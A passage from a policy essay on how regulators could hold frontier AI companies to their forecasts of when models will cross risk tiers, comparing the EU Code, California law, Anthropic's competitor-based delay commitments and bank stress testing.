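| Estimate of when the next tier will be crossed | Yes, and it may be a range | No | No |
| Safety margin | Yes, of no set size | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American laws don't require a range, but they could make a voluntary one enforceable. If a company committed in its California framework to begin security work once a threshold crossing within 14 months became credible, the state could fine it for failing to begin. The risk of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave that commitment out.

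The company could also change its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic supported the law partly because it prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", though they can still abandon them openly.

### Does a wide range excuse everything?

A company that gives a range of 6 to 60 months for reaching the next tier will very probably be right, but it hasn't said when it will start work on safeguards. If it reaches the tier in month 8 and the safeguards aren't ready, it can point out that it warned this could happen that early.

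The law is hard to enforce against forecasts this vague. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a range of 6 to 60 months is rarely false. A failed point forecast is at least embarrassing. A company that predicted it would cross a threshold in 2030 but crossed it in 2027 would have to explain its mistake, and that might lead others to question its other claims.

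But a point forecast doesn't oblige a company to do anything either. A company that forecasts 2030 in good faith and is wrong hasn't committed a violation, and it can revise the date whenever it likes. A wide range has one advantage for a regulator. A company that includes month 6 admits in writing that it thought an early crossing was credible, so if it then made no preparations, the regulator has evidence that the company knew of the danger and ignored it.

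A company that understands this will be tempted to leave out the fastest scenario. In the earlier example with scenarios of 6, 14 and 36 months, dropping the 6-month scenario makes the earliest crossing, and therefore the start of preparations, eight months later. Adding a very slow scenario can also delay preparations if the company chooses its start date by minimax regret. The choice of scenarios therefore matters more when a range carries more legal weight, and under the Code the company makes that choice.

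Companies also make many of the choices behind a reported range. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. A company could report an honest range for a tier defined so loosely that no model would reach it for years. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders spot a convenient definition but wouldn't stop the company from using it.

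I think the objection is right about ranges used on their own. To do better, a regulator would need to set the response in advance, take the choice of scenarios away from the company, or check how the company's earlier ranges turned out.

### Fixing the response in advance

The EU Code already contains most of what a fixed response needs. Companies have to describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when they will reach that tier. The Code lacks a rule connecting the two, such as "We start work on the next tier's safeguards when the 10th percentile of our forecast is no further away than the lead time."

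If the 10th percentile is 14 months away and the safeguards take 12 months, the company must start within two months. If an update brings the 10th percentile forward to 9 months, the company must start at once and may still finish three months late, so it also needs to say what it will hold back in the meantime. The 90th percentile doesn't affect the start date, so the company gains nothing by moving the slow end of its range later.

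The best published example of scenarios paired with planned responses is Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, though its scenarios concern competitors rather than dates. It describes situations in which the company would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that has passed its threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it commits to |
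|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make such an argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| At least one has such a model and can't make the argument | No commitment to delay |
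| The evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards doesn't necessarily require a delay either.

The first two rows are real commitments, more informative than a general promise to be careful. An employee could cite them when asking why the company was going ahead. But they cover the easiest cases. The appendix requires no delay in the race that Anthropic says it is worried about, where some competitor has a dangerous model and weak safeguards.

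The required evidence also makes the commitments easy to escape. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors, each with an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three can is 51 percent, and with five competitors it is 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, which it would often lack because companies keep their most advanced work secret. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies, but says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

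A regulator could reverse the default and require a company to delay unless it can show that a competitor is about to release a similar model without adequate safeguards. The AI Office seems to lean this way. CADE reports that at the July taskforce meeting, the Office stressed that companies should use clauses of this kind only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's policy is voluntary and separate from its legal framework, so the warning doesn't make Appendix A unlawful. But it suggests that the Office might be skeptical if a company relied on something similar to justify a release in Europe.

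Even if a rule fixes how a company must respond to its forecasts, the company still controls the forecasts. It could follow the 10th percentile rule exactly while reporting a 10th percentile date that is far too late.

### Scenarios chosen by an outsider

US bank regulators dealt with a similar problem by writing the scenarios themselves. In early 2009, when few people trusted the banks' own loss estimates, the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a recession worse than most forecasters expected. They published results for each bank and told ten to raise about $75 billion in total.

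The Fed has run such tests regularly since then. It publishes a hypothetical severe recession, and in 2025 this had unemployment rising to 10 percent, house prices falling by a third and commercial property falling by 30 percent. The Fed uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. The result then sets how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, the bank must hold above the basic minimum:

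buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + a year of planned dividends

For example, if a bank's ratio falls from 13 to 9.5 percent and its planned dividends come to 0.6 percent, its buffer is 4.1 percent. The bank must hold this on top of the basic minimum of 4.5 percent, for a total of at least 8.6 percent. If it drops below that level, limits on its dividends and bonuses apply automatically. The very largest banks must hold more.

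The Fed doesn't have to give a probability for the recession, and the banks don't have to agree that it is likely. The banks can't drop the scenario or add a mild one to dilute it. The formula determines in advance what a bank should do, so nobody has to decide that afterwards.

An AI regulator could try the same thing with the safety margin. It might announce that in this year's severe scenario effective compute grows 81x a year. A company that tests every three months and needs six months to prepare its safeguards would then need a margin of

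81^0.75 = 27x

If the company had planned on growth of 9x a year, its margin would be only 5.2x and it would fail the test. It could pass by building the safeguards earlier, acting further below the danger point, or agreeing to hold models back until the safeguards were ready.

One well-known weakness of the bank tests is that the regulator can choose the wrong scenario. In the severe scenario the Fed published in February 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. The Fed then raised rates by more than four percentage points within a year. This reduced the value of the long-term bonds held by Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank was not yet required to take the Fed's test, but the 2022 scenario would have missed its main problem.

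A stress test can also become outdated. Before 2008, a separate US regulator stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a model it had published in full. Both companies met its capital requirement until shortly before the government took them over. In 2015, Federal Reserve economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen concluded that the regulator had failed to update the model with newer data and that its house-price scenario was too mild.

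This makes it hard for a regulator to decide how much to publish. If companies know every detail, they can prepare for the test instead of the danger, but without those details they will complain that they can't plan. Banks sued the Fed over its secrecy in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and take comments on its scenarios. An official scenario can also lead every company to prepare for the same danger and neglect others.

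An AI regulator could set an official scenario to stop companies from choosing an easy one, and also require a reverse stress test to help find dangers the official scenario leaves out. In a reverse stress test, the company has to describe what would make its plan fail. The EU Code comes close to requiring this when it calls for the foreseeable conditions under which a safety argument would no longer hold.

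AI is harder to stress-test than banking for at least two reasons. Bank regulators have long records of how loans performed in past recessions and can measure capital in dollars, but there is no comparable measure of how much protection a misuse filter provides. The second reason is staffing. When the Code came out, the experts who had led its drafting warned in the same document that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office. They wanted a technical foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. Writing scenarios would require work like the office's November review of capabilities and research automation, and a stress test would require much more of it.

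### Scoring past ranges

The remaining option is to let companies choose their own ranges and keep a record of how accurate they turn out to be. The EU Code offers a legal basis for this because it requires the safety margin to account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The interval score penalizes wide ranges, so a company couldn't get a good record by always answering "6 to 60 months".

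A regulator could enforce the 10th percentile rule by counting how often a company crosses a tier before its stated 10th percentile date. An honest company should cross early about one time in ten. Suppose a less honest company reports dates so late that its true chance of crossing early is 40 percent, and the regulator investigates any company with three or more early crossings in eight forecasts. If the forecasts are independent, the regulator would catch 68 percent of such companies and wrongly investigate about 4 percent of honest ones.

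However, eight forecasts would take a long time to collect. The Code requires every company to assess four risks, and a company may cross a tier in any one of them only every year or two. The forecasts also aren't independent. A regulator would probably do better to also ask for forecasts that resolve within months, such as the next model's scores on the tests that define the tier. A company that was repeatedly surprised by its own models would then have to plan on an earlier date.

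The same record can set the size of a safety margin. Suppose a company has divided the highest ability outsiders later got out of a model by its own estimate, for each of 19 models, and the ratios run from 1 to 3. If the next model is similar to the others, there is a one in 20 chance that its ratio will be the largest so far, so a margin of 3x is enough 95 percent of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but the arrival of reasoning models shows how a new model can differ from earlier ones.

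Someone also has to decide when a company has crossed a tier. If the company decides, it can declare the crossing late to protect its record, and Karnofsky has described how strong the pressure to do that can be. The AI Office can now run its own evaluations, and according to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

Companies can't be scored individually if their forecasts are pooled anonymously. The AI Office could instead collect forecasts under each company's name, publish only the pooled result, and use the individual records when it reviews safety margins. Companies might be less candid if they knew this, but they would also know that an optimistic forecast this year could mean a larger margin the next.
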